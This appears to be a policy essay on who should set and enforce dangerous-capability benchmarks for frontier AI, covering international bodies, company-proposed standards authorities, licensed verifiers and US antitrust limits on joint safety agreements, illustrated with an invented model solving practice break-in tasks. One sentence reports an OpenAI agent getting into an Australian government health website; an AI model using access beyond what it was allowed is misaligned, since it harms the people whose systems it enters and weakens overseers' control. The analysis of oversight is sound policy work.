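The two organisations' best-known AI standard is ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023. It describes a system for managing AI, in which an organisation assigns responsibility, assesses risks, keeps records and makes improvements. An auditor can certify that the system exists and works. But the standard sets no limit on how many practice break-ins a model can complete, so Heron's developer could hold a valid certificate whether Heron solved 31 tasks or 52.

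ISO and IEC are better suited to the parts of a benchmark that change slowly. A standard could define what counts as a run, what a test report must contain, and how testers should describe a harness. The tasks themselves need frequent replacement and some secrecy, so they shouldn't go through the joint ISO/IEC committee, whose published standards anyone can buy. China also takes part in the committee, which helps with a worldwide reporting format but would be a serious problem for secret attack tasks.

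### The G20

Britain takes over the presidency of the G20 group of the largest economies in January 2027. The Associated Press' *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles* reports that Burnham wants to use the year to negotiate a global AI agreement for leaders to ratify at a summit in Manchester in November. He told a parliamentary committee that humans must remain in control of AI.

This is the only plan here that specifies both who is responsible and a date. But "ratify" overstates what a G20 summit can usually do. Leaders there can endorse a text, but if it were a treaty, each country would then have to approve it under its own constitution. In the United States, that normally requires two-thirds of the Senate.

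The G20 includes China, Russia and Saudi Arabia, and it works by consensus, so it can't settle a benchmark that democracies want to keep among themselves. Its membership fits the final step of Amodei's plan much better, because that step includes authoritarian governments. G20 members might agree on a definition of a serious AI incident, or on a ban that all of them find easy to accept, but their interests differ so much that they are unlikely to agree by November on how many of 100 break-ins a model may complete.

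Burnham could still make good use of the year by keeping the two projects separate. Members of the Network, which Britain coordinates, could work on a test together while the whole G20 negotiates something narrower.

### How the candidates compare

| Body | Membership | Funding | Access to models | Power to decide | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| International Network | Ten original members, including the US, UK, EU and Japan | Each government pays for its own institute | Only through its members' agreements with companies | None over companies | Months for a joint exercise |
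| G7 | Seven democracies, with the EU | The country holding the presidency | None | Political statements by consensus | About five months for the Hiroshima code |
| OECD | About forty countries, mostly rich democracies | Members' contributions | None; companies report on themselves | Can bind members that don't abstain, by consensus | Over fifteen months for the Hiroshima reporting framework |
| ISO and IEC | National standards bodies worldwide, including China's | Members' fees and sales of standards | None | Voluntary standards by vote | About three years |
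| G20 | Nineteen countries, the EU and the African Union | The country holding the presidency | None | Political statements by consensus | One summit a year; the British one is in November 2027 |

These bodies are better at convening than at the other two jobs a government could do. They cannot make an agreement between rivals lawful, because national and EU authorities handle competition law, and they can carry out testing only through the Network's members.

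They could still divide much of the work among themselves. The institutes in the Network could write the benchmark tasks and the testing method, and run the tests. The OECD could collect the results in a common format and keep the repository. Once the method stopped changing every few months, ISO and IEC could turn the stable parts into a standard. None of this requires a treaty, and most of it could begin with the countries already willing to take part.

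The Network could report that Heron had solved 52 tasks, and the OECD could publish the number, but governments would have to set the limit of 40, either separately or in a forum they all accepted. Separate limits would be easier to get, and Japan's position suggests that some governments would insist on them.

### Japan's case for different approaches

Japan took part in the Paris meeting but declined to sign the result. Minoru Kihara, the chief cabinet secretary, said Japan was still considering its response in light of international discussions and that nobody should prejudge a particular approach at this stage, according to the Japanese site ASCII.jp. In a statement also printed there, Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi shared the goal of safe frontier AI and named loss of control as a security problem alongside cyberattacks, but said there can be various approaches to achieving that goal,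 including different forms of oversight.

Takaichi promised to use the expertise of Japan's AI safety institute and to work more closely with other countries on assessing risks and sharing information. She said that Japan was reviewing its AI law to deal with new problems, and that she would press other countries to make effective use of the Hiroshima process, which Japan launched. Jiji Press' *Takaichi Seeks Int'l AI Cooperation at France-Hosted Meeting* adds that the government wants to host an AI summit soon. Japan is interested in cooperating, but may prefer to continue with the Hiroshima process.

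The objection is a little surprising, because the Paris text already leaves standards to national authorities. A Japanese regulator could have set a lighter standard than a French one without breaking any commitment. Perhaps the objection was to the promise of "strict compliance" under official oversight, which might be more than a country that relies mainly on guidance and cooperation with industry would want.

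Japan's view is compatible with a common benchmark if countries run the same tests and differ only in how they respond to the results. Suppose institutes in Tokyo and Paris run the same test and both find that Heron solves 52 tasks. Japan might ask the developer for a written explanation, while France might require a working filter before release. Each government could still learn from the other's results. But if Tokyo also used its own tasks and harness, and found that Heron solved 35, the two governments would first have to find out whether they disagreed about the model or only about the test.

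Countries could therefore plausibly compromise by sharing a common measurement while each decides the consequences of the result. Japan's enthusiasm for joint risk assessment suggests that it might accept this arrangement. However, companies would still be treated unequally. Heron's developer would lose six weeks of French sales while it repaired the filter, whereas a rival that sold only in Japan would not lose sales in this way.

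### The Dumfries House Principles

Agreement is easier to reach when it doesn't have to settle any of this. In September 2026 King Charles III invited leaders of AI companies to Dumfries House, a country house in Scotland. The Ditchley Foundation, a British charity that works on transatlantic relations, then arranged confidential discussions and published ten principles on 4 December. According to IT-Online's *AI leaders get behind AI principles* (2026), the principles are meant to set out values and limits by which people might judge their choices, "not to prescribe a regulatory system".

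Some of the principles are quite specific. Freedom Bunker's *‘Little Time To Lose’* (2026) reports that only a person may decide to kill or convict somebody, or to withhold care or freedom, and that this person must actually make the decision, not just approve a machine's choice. Others are very broad, such as the requirement that AI be "safe, honest and transparent by design" and share its benefits and burdens fairly.

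Sources disagree on whether the companies signed the principles. LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, citing the BBC, calls Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft signatories. Freedom Bunker reports that they helped draft the principles and agreed to them, but that none formally signed, and that royal sources treated their drafting work and their presence at the launch as voluntary support. The difference has little practical effect because there is no enforcement and no duty to report.

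Google and Nvidia supported these principles but hadn't signed the Paris text a month earlier. They may have had several reasons, but one obvious difference is that the Paris text called for developers to have shutdown mechanisms and disclose known risks, while the principles called for nothing an outsider could check.

They also don't address the main disagreement about pacing. George Osborne, who runs OpenAI's work with governments, said at the launch that developers must ensure that safety "sets the pace of progress". Jensen Huang, representing Nvidia at the September meeting, had argued that each company was responsible for deploying its models safely and that a coordinated pause was not the answer. Both companies could support the same ten principles because "safe by design" doesn't specify who should wait, or for how long. Under that wording, Heron's developer could call its model safe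 because the filter stopped 177 of 200 attacks, and a critic could dispute this by citing the 23 it missed.

The meetings may still have been worth holding. Andrew Rogoyski of the Surrey Institute for People-Centred AI told the Associated Press that Britain has a voice in these discussions partly because it isn't one of the two countries leading the race. A king and a charity can bring rivals together without seeming to regulate them, and Charles said the talks included robust debate and some disagreement. Companies that have argued in confidence for two months may find it easier to discuss a test. But John Lazar, the president of the Royal Academy of Engineering, said engineers still have to put the principles into practice, including by testing systems as they change and making clear who is accountable at each stage.

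The principles leave rules on the gravest dangers to governments. Red lines on biological weapons, on AI that copies itself without human help, and on attacks on critical systems "should require international agreement", according to Freedom Bunker's summary. The document doesn't name a body that should negotiate that agreement.

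## Would a new body do better, and who should control it?

None of the existing international bodies can block a model. In the summer of 2026, the heads of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI each proposed a new body that could, at least eventually. Shortly before, in June, the Trump administration had used an export-control order to freeze Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models overnight. Anthropic then spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release without any established procedure, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). OpenAI, hoping to avoid the same treatment, agreed to launch GPT-5.6 only to government-vetted partners. The US government could therefore already block a model, but developers couldn't know in advance which ones it would block, or why.

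### Three designs

Amodei's June proposal is often called an "FAA for AI", after the Federal Aviation Administration. Besides the power to block a model, Amodei wants fines that are based on a company's worldwide revenue and rise with each violation. Each developer would also hire at least one qualified outside evaluator, who would publish a review of the developer's own tests. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* describes an agency that could block releases from its first day, but in Anthropic's own summary, policymakers could begin with a lighter approach.

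*A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, published in July by Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposes a standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the private organisation that regulates American stockbrokers. The body would choose the benchmarks used to decide which models count as frontier, and might replace outdated tests every quarter. It would at first write the tests in consultation with the companies, and later develop its own and keep them hidden. Companies would at first submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the process had proved reliable, a model would have to pass before anyone could deploy it in the United States. The body could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading laboratories.

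According to Axios's summary, Altman argued in the Financial Times for an American-led international forum, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), to certify countries, companies and safety standards. Those that complied would get access to frontier models and markets.

| | Amodei's agency | Hassabis's standards body | Altman's forum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the benchmark | Developers choose their tests under government rules; in the November version, an agency sets the thresholds | The body, at first together with the companies | The forum certifies standards; who drafts them is open |
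| Who pays | Developers hire their evaluators; taxpayers would presumably fund the agency | Mostly the industry | Open |
| Who can refuse a model | The government | Nobody at first, later the body | The forum, by withholding certification |
| Voice for other democracies | None in the agency | No guaranteed seats; Hassabis hopes that shared international standards will follow | A place in a forum that the United States leads |

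A compulsory version of Hassabis's test would also bind foreign developers who want American customers. Kahn (2026), in *A FINRA for AI?*, compares this to medicines, where many countries rely in practice on the US drug regulator's decisions. A French company would have to pass the American test, and France might adopt the result, but neither would have a vote on the threshold. Kahn adds that the system would not cover a model that a government built for its own military and never sold in the United States.

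### How well do the originals work?

Aviation has the best record of the three. From February 2009 to January 2025, no crash of an American passenger airline killed more than one person. The FAA can refuse to certify an aircraft design and can ground aircraft already in service. But it has too few engineers to check everything, so it authorizes manufacturers' own employees to do much of the checking.

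The Boeing 737 MAX showed the danger of this. A false reading from a single sensor could cause one of the aircraft's systems to push its nose down, and two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, killed 346 people. After the first crash, the FAA estimated that without a fix there could be about 15 more over the life of the fleet. The agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the fix, and grounded it only after the second crash, later than China and the European Union did. An AI agency would have a worse version of this problem, because even fewer people outside the companies understand the product.

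FINRA writes rules for brokers, inspects them, and can fine or expel them. Its authority comes from the law. Brokers who deal with the public must generally belong to it, and a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), approves its rules and hears appeals.

Kahn reports several complaints that FINRA is too lenient. Senator Elizabeth Warren accuses it of favouring the firms that fund it over small investors. SLCG, a consultancy that advises litigators who sue brokers and so isn't a neutral source, examined the first year in which FINRA could label high-risk firms "restricted". It found at least 13 that deserved the label, but FINRA had given it to none. Brad Bennett, FINRA's former head of enforcement, says that some large firms find it cheaper to pay an occasional fine than to comply. His criticism is harder to dismiss because he used to impose the fines.

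Of these models, the IAEA is the least like the body its advocate wants to build, because it doesn't certify companies. Its inspectors check whether states' declared uranium and plutonium are where they should be, and its board can report violations to the UN Security Council, where any permanent member can veto action. Iraq ran a secret weapons programme in the 1980s while inspectors visited its declared sites. In 1992 inspectors found that North Korea's account of its plutonium was wrong, but the country expelled them ten years later and tested a bomb in 2006.

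Altman's forum could cut off access to models and markets, a penalty the IAEA lacks. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes restricting chip imports instead. An international agency would certify countries' rules for frontier AI, and countries without certification couldn't import advanced chips. Belfield argues that chips are easier to control than nuclear goods, since many steps in the supply chain involve only one to three companies, compared with 6 to 59 manufacturers for each controlled nuclear item. He admits that the plan would make much less sense if developers stopped needing enormous concentrations of chips, and that building such institutions may take decades. The agency would judge whether a country had an adequate hacking test, but it wouldn't decide whether Heron, the invented model that solved 52 of 100 practice break-ins,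 could go on sale.

### What the companies have set up

The industry already has its own organisation, the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in July 2023. Amazon and Meta joined the following year. The Forum publishes guidance on testing and safety frameworks and supports outside research, and its members have agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. But it doesn't test its members' models or set a threshold for them, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google still each define a dangerous level of biological help differently.

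On 15 September, three days after Amodei's essay, OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The idea came from Hassabis's proposal. Bloomberg reported that the companies had been cooperating for several weeks, according to Kitson's *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety* (2026). OpenAI's Chris Lehane compared the collaboration to aviation, where rivals have worked together on safety for decades, and said collective safety mattered more than an antitrust exemption.

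Citing unnamed sources, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported nine days later that the three companies hoped to launch the body by early 2027, without government oversight. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) gives the body's tentative name and notes that its enforcement powers are still undefined. The companies don't appear to have launched it by early December, and two of the three reported founders haven't publicly described the plan in any detail.

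*报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, by 李, gives the fullest account of the plan, in Chinese, relaying The Information's reporting. The authority would support outside testing before release, write rules for reporting incidents, specify how companies should carry out their existing voluntary promises, and accredit auditors. It would also set the benchmarks used to decide which models need evaluation. The working group hadn't decided whether the authority should run tests itself, and some members wanted to supplement the tests of CAISI, the government's testing centre, which they considered under-resourced.

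The original idea included federal oversight. According to 李, the White House had drafted an order for a public-private regulator, but the effort stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia publicly opposed it. Officials then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves first.

This removes the most important part of FINRA. A broker who leaves FINRA generally can't deal with the public any more, whereas a company that left the new authority could keep selling its models. The authority would also depend heavily on each member's fees. FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms, so it can expel one without harming its budget. If three companies paid equal shares, losing one would cost the authority a third of its income. It might still write a good common test, which the Forum hasn't done, but it would find it hard to fail a founding company's model.

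Stan notes that 21 countries and the European Union called for international oversight of frontier AI two days before The Information's report. The authority's design, as reported so far, does not include a seat for any of them.

### Verifiers with a state licence

California has chosen another design, in which private organisations assess AI models and the state decides who is qualified to do so. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) describes two recently signed bills. SB 813 creates a framework for independent verification organisations that assess AI models for safety and risk. AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors, who check whether systems comply with state law, and sets standards for the auditors' independence, transparency and integrity.

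Using verifiers spares the state from hiring hundreds of hacking experts itself, but it is risky because verifiers compete for business from the companies they judge. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks chose and paid the agencies that rated their mortgage securities, and the agencies gave top ratings to securities that later collapsed. Suppose one Californian verifier has a good harness and finds that Heron solves 52 tasks, while another has a poor one and finds 35. If the threshold is 40, Heron's developer has a reason to hire the second verifier, which then has little reason to improve its harness.

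In November, Governor Gavin Newsom published recommendations that would deal with part of this problem. The state would set the baseline standards and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. If the standards covered the harness and elicitation as well as the threshold, developers would gain much less by shopping around among verifiers. California could also assign verifiers to companies, so that a verifier wouldn't lose business by failing a model.

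Some politicians want government to do more of the work. MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI* describes a plan from Senator Maria Cantwell, who may chair the Senate's commerce committee from January. Under it, NIST, CAISI's parent institute, would write the standards, government and independent experts would test models continuously, and auditors would check each covered model before release. On 10 November, after an OpenAI agent had got into an Australian government health website, Australia's government announced plans for a regulator. The regulator would enforce the rules, and the country's AI safety institute would supply the technical expertise, according to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026). The government hasn't published any thresholds yet, but the rules would apply to every frontier company that wants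 to operate in Australia. That would give the country more influence over American developers than a promise of consultation from an American body.

### Would the big companies write rules to suit themselves?

Aidan Gomez, head of the Canadian developer Cohere, has accused the leading American laboratories of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google working to create AI standards body* quotes him as saying that AI needs guardrails, and that the dispute is over who writes them and whose interests they protect. The American Conservative compares today's definitions of a frontier developer to the size limit in a plan proposed during the Great Depression by Gerard Swope, the president of General Electric. Swope's plan called for trade associations that would keep prices high, and covered only firms with at least 50 employees.

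Regulatory capture can take two forms, and critics of these plans tend to worry about only one. Rules may be so expensive to follow that small rivals give up, or so lenient that the big companies never have to change anything. An industry could get both kinds of rule at once. Suppose the leading companies' best models solve between 45 and 55 of the Heron tasks. The companies might agree on a threshold of 60, which none of their models reaches, and on a $20 million audit for every developer that wants to sell a model. A start-up whose model solves 15 tasks would then pay for an audit it didn't need, while Heron would go on sale without safeguards.

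The published proposals do fairly well against the first worry. Hassabis exempts models below the frontier, including those from start-ups and universities, and the revenue and spending conditions in Anthropic's June framework would have much the same effect. 李 reports that the new authority's first round of evaluations would probably leave out Meta and many open-source developers. Rules that bind only the companies that wrote them are unlikely to crush competitors. But once Meta's models cross the threshold, it could be bound by rules its rivals wrote. Open developers have another reason to worry, because they can't easily add a filter to a model that people have already downloaded.

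There is much less protection against lenient rules. Kahn quotes Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher and the scientific director of the safety nonprofit LawZero. Bengio understood the pragmatic case for a voluntary start, but said the plan needed a clear route to mandatory rules and called for independent audits. David Sacks, who had opposed most regulation of AI, thought Hassabis's idea had merit and preferred it to direct government regulation. Their difference makes sense, because an industry body is more reassuring to someone who mainly fears a heavy-handed state than to someone who mainly fears a reckless company.

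The companies' self-interest doesn't show that the rules they propose would be bad. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that Amodei's concern is genuine, but argues that Anthropic consistently supports regulation that gives it an advantage. Karpf's claim would be easier to test if companies published what they asked for. Outsiders could then check whether a developer had argued for a threshold of 60 after privately measuring its own model at 52.

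### Who can judge a laboratory?

Karpf's better argument is about the embedded evaluators. Amodei cites the supervisors who work inside banks as a precedent, but Karpf replies that banks admit them because the government requires it. He says Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000, so an evaluator who works beside its staff for a fifth of their pay will eventually apply to join them. If evaluators get similar pay instead, he expects the money to come from Anthropic's investors. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) adds that the companies can limit evaluators' access or stop using them.

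The field is also very small. 李 reports that the people the working group discussed as scientific advisers to the new authority included Beth Barnes, who founded METR, and Paul Christiano, who sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board and advises CAISI. It isn't clear that anyone had approached either of them. Both are well qualified, but both used to work at OpenAI, and METR began as a team inside a research centre that Christiano founded. If they took the jobs, people with close professional ties would be advising the standard-setter, the government's tester and the best-known private evaluator.

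Excluding everyone with such ties would also cause problems. Kahn reports that the Trump administration removed CAISI's first choice of director this year, Colin Burns, because he had once worked for Anthropic. A government that rejects anyone who has worked at a leading laboratory loses most of the people who know how to get the best performance out of a model. Without that skill, even an independent tester may get the wrong result.

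Large commercial firms have fewer personal ties to the laboratories, but they depend on their clients for income. The American Conservative says that Anthropic has hired Accenture, a consultancy, as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years. If that is right, Accenture will receive $200 million a year from one company, 20 times CAISI's budget. That is a small share of Accenture's revenue, but a small share doesn't guarantee independence. Arthur Andersen, the auditor that Karpf cites as a warning, approved accounts that hid the energy company Enron's debts, even though the roughly $52 million it earned from Enron in 2000 was well under 1 percent of Andersen's revenue.

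### What might keep the body honest

Hassabis told Axios that he wanted a board with an independent majority, including winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, alongside people from industry, government and open-source projects. His essay mentions independent experts and open-source representatives, but not an independent majority. FINRA's board already has more public members than industry members, and critics still accuse it of leniency, so an independent majority is a weaker safeguard than it seems. Board members meet only a few times a year and depend on what the staff tell them.

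Money probably matters more. After Enron collapsed, Congress created a board to inspect auditors and funded it mainly through a compulsory levy on listed companies. It also barred a firm from auditing a company if one of the company's top finance executives had worked on its audit for that firm within the previous year. An AI standards body could copy both rules. Developers would pay the levy whether or not they liked the results, and the body would choose and pay the evaluators, so a company could no longer punish a critical evaluator by hiring another one. But a compulsory levy requires a law, so the planned authority couldn't impose one by itself.

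SEC commissioners often publish dissents when they lose a vote, and a standards body could easily do the same when its board sets a threshold. If two of nine members thought a threshold of 40 was too high, governments and journalists could read their reasons. Evaluators need a similar right to publish their conclusions. OpenAI's lawyers could have blocked parts of METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol, and readers would then have been unable to tell whether a favourable conclusion had been edited. A better contract would let a company remove trade secrets and dangerous details, but not the conclusion.

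A more unusual proposal would take the central decision away from both companies and governments. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore (2026) and the Taiwanese politician Audrey Tang compare the AI race to hunters who need everyone's help to catch a stag. Each would rather share the stag than catch a hare alone, and goes after the hare only when he stops trusting the others. Likewise, companies and countries would slow down if each could be sure that the rest were doing so. Landemore and Tang argue that evaluators can't provide this assurance if the laboratories hire them and define the risk thresholds. They propose a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of both the laboratories and national governments.

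Specialists can write the 100 hacking tasks and estimate how much harm a model that solves 25, 40 or 60 of them might do. Randomly chosen citizens could then decide how much of that risk to accept and how long a delay is justified to reduce it, since Heron's developer has no special authority on either question. Previous assemblies suggest that their effect depends on what politicians have committed to do with the recommendations. Ireland's assembly recommended changing the country's abortion law, and parliament put the question to a referendum, which passed in 2018. In France, Macron promised to pass on a climate assembly's proposals "without filter", but then dropped or weakened many of them. If an assembly chose a limit of 40 tasks, the government would need to have agreed beforehand to enforce it, including against its own country's companies.

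## Does competition law allow rivals to agree on benchmarks?

Until a government enforces a limit on dangerous models, rival companies would have to agree on one themselves. American competition law probably lets them design a test together and recommend a threshold. They would take a serious legal risk if they promised one another not to release a model that failed the test, and a greater risk if they agreed to limit the computing power they used for training.

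### What Section 1 prohibits

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Almost any contract restrains somebody's trade, so courts apply the section only to unreasonable restraints. The section also covers only agreements. If the developer of the invented model Heron decides on its own to delay the model's release, it doesn't violate Section 1, even if its rivals welcome the delay.

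Courts condemn some agreements outright, or "per se" in legal language. According to Holland & Knight, these include agreements to fix prices, rig bids, divide up markets and restrict output. Once a plaintiff proves that rivals made such an agreement, the rivals can't defend it by showing that it did some good. Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

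A restriction can also avoid being automatically illegal if it is reasonably necessary to a legitimate joint project. Lawyers call such a restriction an ancillary restraint, and one without such a project "naked". Mondaq's *Collaborations In The Chemicals Industry* describes a legitimate project in which more than 50 chemical companies share assessments and audits of their suppliers. AI companies that shared an auditor could make a similar argument.

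Rivals that agree to limit competition may not be able to defend the agreement on safety grounds. An association of engineers banned its members from competing on price, arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The US Supreme Court rejected this defence in 1978 because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. Heron's developer could still argue that a common test improves competition by helping hospitals compare models before they buy. But an argument that competition between developers was too dangerous to continue would be much like the one the Court rejected.

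If an agreement breaks US antitrust law, private plaintiffs can recover three times their losses, and state attorneys general can sue even if federal officials decide not to. In the worst cases, a company can face a criminal fine of $100 million or more, and its executives can face up to ten years in prison.

### Four agreements, from safe to dangerous

Suppose Heron's developer and three rivals share their test methods, exchanging the 100 tasks, the harness and the scoring rule so that each can run the test in the same way. This carries the least legal risk of the four agreements, because each company still decides what to build and when to sell it. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) lists joint testing among the ways laboratories could find dangers that one of them would miss alone.

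The main danger is that the companies also exchange commercial secrets. If Heron's developer told its rivals that Heron had scored 52 and would go on sale in March, they could adjust their own release dates. An independent tester could collect the scores and keep each one from the other companies until the model is released. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, but only models that were already public. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, suggests that they may have excluded unreleased models because they feared competition authorities.

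Adopting a common threshold is a little riskier. The companies would publish 40 tasks as the level at which they recommend extra safeguards, and each would decide for itself whether to follow the recommendation. Industries often set safety standards like this, and courts usually apply the rule of reason to them. The companies could still be held liable if they used the standard against a rival. In the 1980s, makers of steel electrical conduit packed a standards meeting with new members to vote down plastic conduit, and the Supreme Court held that the vote was not immune from competition law.

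The threshold also has to be a minimum. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the big American car makers over an alleged agreement not to compete in developing and installing pollution controls. The companies settled without admitting to one. AI companies could similarly break the law by agreeing that none of them would add safeguards to a model that scored under 40. The agreement would save each of them money, and it could be illegal even though customers wouldn't pay more.

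Under the third agreement, each company promises the others not to release a model that fails the test. Heron would have to stay off the market until its filter worked. Its developer could no longer decide for itself whether to release it, and customers would wait six weeks for a product they might want now. A court could treat the promise as a restriction of output and condemn it outright, or it could treat it as a safety standard with an enforcement clause and apply the rule of reason.

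In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, Felstead (2026) examines a stronger version, proposed by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, in which one model's failure also obliges other developers to pause work on similar models. He sees little legal risk if each laboratory decides for itself under public pressure, and a high risk if they sign a formal agreement. The risk is in between if each has a separate contract with the same auditor, because one laboratory's bad result still stops another's work. His most troubling point is that the firm commitments, notification, verification and penalties that make a pause work are also good evidence of an illegal agreement.

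Separate public promises may still raise competition concerns if each depends on the others. In 1939 the US Supreme Court found a conspiracy among film distributors who had never agreed directly with one another. Each had accepted the same proposal, knowing that the others had received it too. Anthropic's policy of following certain recommendations when other developers do the same might therefore carry more legal risk than an unconditional promise, although it makes more commercial sense.

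An agreement to cap training compute carries the most antitrust risk. Suppose the four companies agree not to use more than 10^27 operations to train any model before 2028. The cap applies whether or not a model is dangerous, so the companies can't defend it as a response to a failed test. It would also save each of them a lot of money on chips and electricity, which would make a judge doubt their motives. Holland & Knight contrasts a joint promise to slow capability development, which looks like a cartel, with a promise to invest jointly in safety research while each company sets its own timetable, which looks like ordinary research.

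Most of these lawyers therefore draw the line where a company gives up its own decision about what to develop or release, because competition law assumes that customers benefit when rivals make those decisions separately. The line is not exact. Mondaq, for example, lists technical standards alongside release dates and training budgets as subjects that need care. But a shared test with a recommended threshold falls on the safer side, while a joint limit on compute clearly does not.

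### Six ways to gain certainty

Companies that want more than a lawyer's opinion have several options. The table compares what each could cover.

| Route | What it could cover | Protection from private lawsuits |
|---|---|---|
| Justice Department business review letter | The exact agreement that the companies describe | None, though a court may find it persuasive |
| New agency guidelines | General types of cooperation, such as joint tests | None, though a court may find them persuasive |
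| 2014 statement on cybersecurity | Technical information about threats and defences | None |
| National Cooperative Research and Production Act | Joint research, and the work of an open standards body | Rule of reason, and single instead of triple damages |
| Voluntary agreement under the Defense Production Act | Possibly all four agreements, if officials link them to national defence | A legal defence for conduct within the agreement |
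| New statutory exemption | Whatever Congress decides | Complete, if Congress provides it |

Companies can describe a planned agreement to the Justice Department and request a business review letter, which states whether the department currently intends to challenge it. This would suit a shared test, because the companies could submit the tasks, the rules for handling secrets and the proposed threshold. A promise not to release failing models would be harder to clear. The department could still challenge the agreement later, and the letter doesn't bind anyone else. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which also enforces competition law, offers similar advisory opinions.

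General guidelines would help more companies at once. The two agencies published guidelines on collaboration between competitors in 2000 and withdrew them in December 2024, calling them out of date. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026) reported in July that the agencies were working on a replacement. Felstead would like the new guidelines to describe when a pause comes under the rule of reason. That would be valuable, but private plaintiffs could still argue that the agencies had misread the law.

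In a narrower 2014 statement, the same agencies reassured companies that they can usually share technical information about cyberattacks, such as the signature of a piece of malware or a way to block it. AI companies could rely on the statement by analogy to warn one another about a trick that gets past their filters, but it doesn't address thresholds or release dates. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 went further and gave this kind of sharing an antitrust exemption. However, Congress set the act to expire in September 2025 and later extended it only for short periods, so companies would need to check that it still applied.

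The National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which dates from 1984, guarantees that courts will judge qualifying joint ventures under the rule of reason. If the companies also notify the agencies within 90 days, the act limits what plaintiffs can recover, so subscribers who proved losses of $100 million would get $100 million instead of $300 million. Felstead thinks that well-drafted agreements on safety research could qualify, but the act excludes agreements to restrict output. He suggests that Congress amend it to allow restrictions that respond to a specific danger, provided they are public, temporary and open to review.

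Since 2004 the same act has also protected organisations that write standards, as long as they are open, balance the interests involved, and allow appeals. This protection doesn't extend to the companies that take part. To qualify, the standards body that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are planning would need to admit more than its founders, and even then the founders could face triple damages.

The Defense Production Act is the least discussed option and possibly the strongest already available. It lets the government sponsor a voluntary agreement among companies to help with national defence. Companies that keep to the agreement's terms have a defence against antitrust claims. The attorney general must first find that no agreement less harmful to competition would achieve the purpose, and officials must supervise the meetings and keep records. In 2020 the Federal Emergency Management Agency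 used this power to let medical equipment suppliers coordinate during the pandemic.

That agreement was meant to get more supplies to hospitals, whereas a compute cap would reduce what companies produce. A cyberattack threshold would be easier to justify, because the act's definition of national defence includes protecting critical infrastructure. The obstacle is political, because the same administration would have to sponsor the agreement, and Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* quotes President Trump as calling the idea of AI taking over the world a hoax.

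A new statutory exemption could cover any of the four agreements and stop private lawsuits, but it would be the hardest option to correct if the companies misused it. Felstead thinks a binding law would be cleaner. If Congress required developers to stop at a certain threshold, they wouldn't need to agree with one another.

### Why an official's approval isn't enough

In the 1930s American oil companies bought up surplus petrol to keep prices from falling. They argued in court that federal officials had known about and approved the programme. The Supreme Court ruled in 1940 that even if officials had approved, the companies had no immunity, because Congress had set a specific procedure for getting it and the companies hadn't followed it.

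The White House Accord of September 2026, which Trump signed, has the companies meet regularly to develop standards. Officials also reportedly told three laboratories to agree on standards among themselves before the government got involved. Neither gives the companies immunity from antitrust suits. Trump's signature might make his Justice Department less likely to sue, but a subscriber, a state attorney general or the next administration still could. Government mediation that only puts an official in the room therefore gives the companies much less legal protection than a formal agreement under the Defense Production Act.

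States have more power to protect such agreements than federal officials acting informally. A state can shelter an agreement from the Sherman Act if its law clearly replaces competition with regulation and its officials actively supervise what the companies do. California's new register of auditors probably doesn't meet these conditions, since the state would have to review the companies' decisions and not just the auditors' qualifications.

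Rivals can also generally lobby for a law together without violating competition law, even if the law would hurt their competitors. The four companies can therefore ask Congress to impose a threshold of 40 with much less legal risk than if they agreed to it among themselves.

### Do the companies need an exemption?

CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal* quotes Amodei's request in September for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Two days later, Altman said that OpenAI welcomed federal safety rules but didn't need to wait for an exemption before starting work.

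The requests seem to have grown. Koenig (2026) reports in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* that by 7 October companies had approached both Congress and regulators about a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. An official could reasonably grant a waiver for conversations, which would cover little more than the first agreement about Heron, but refuse a waiver for a slowdown, which would cover the compute cap.

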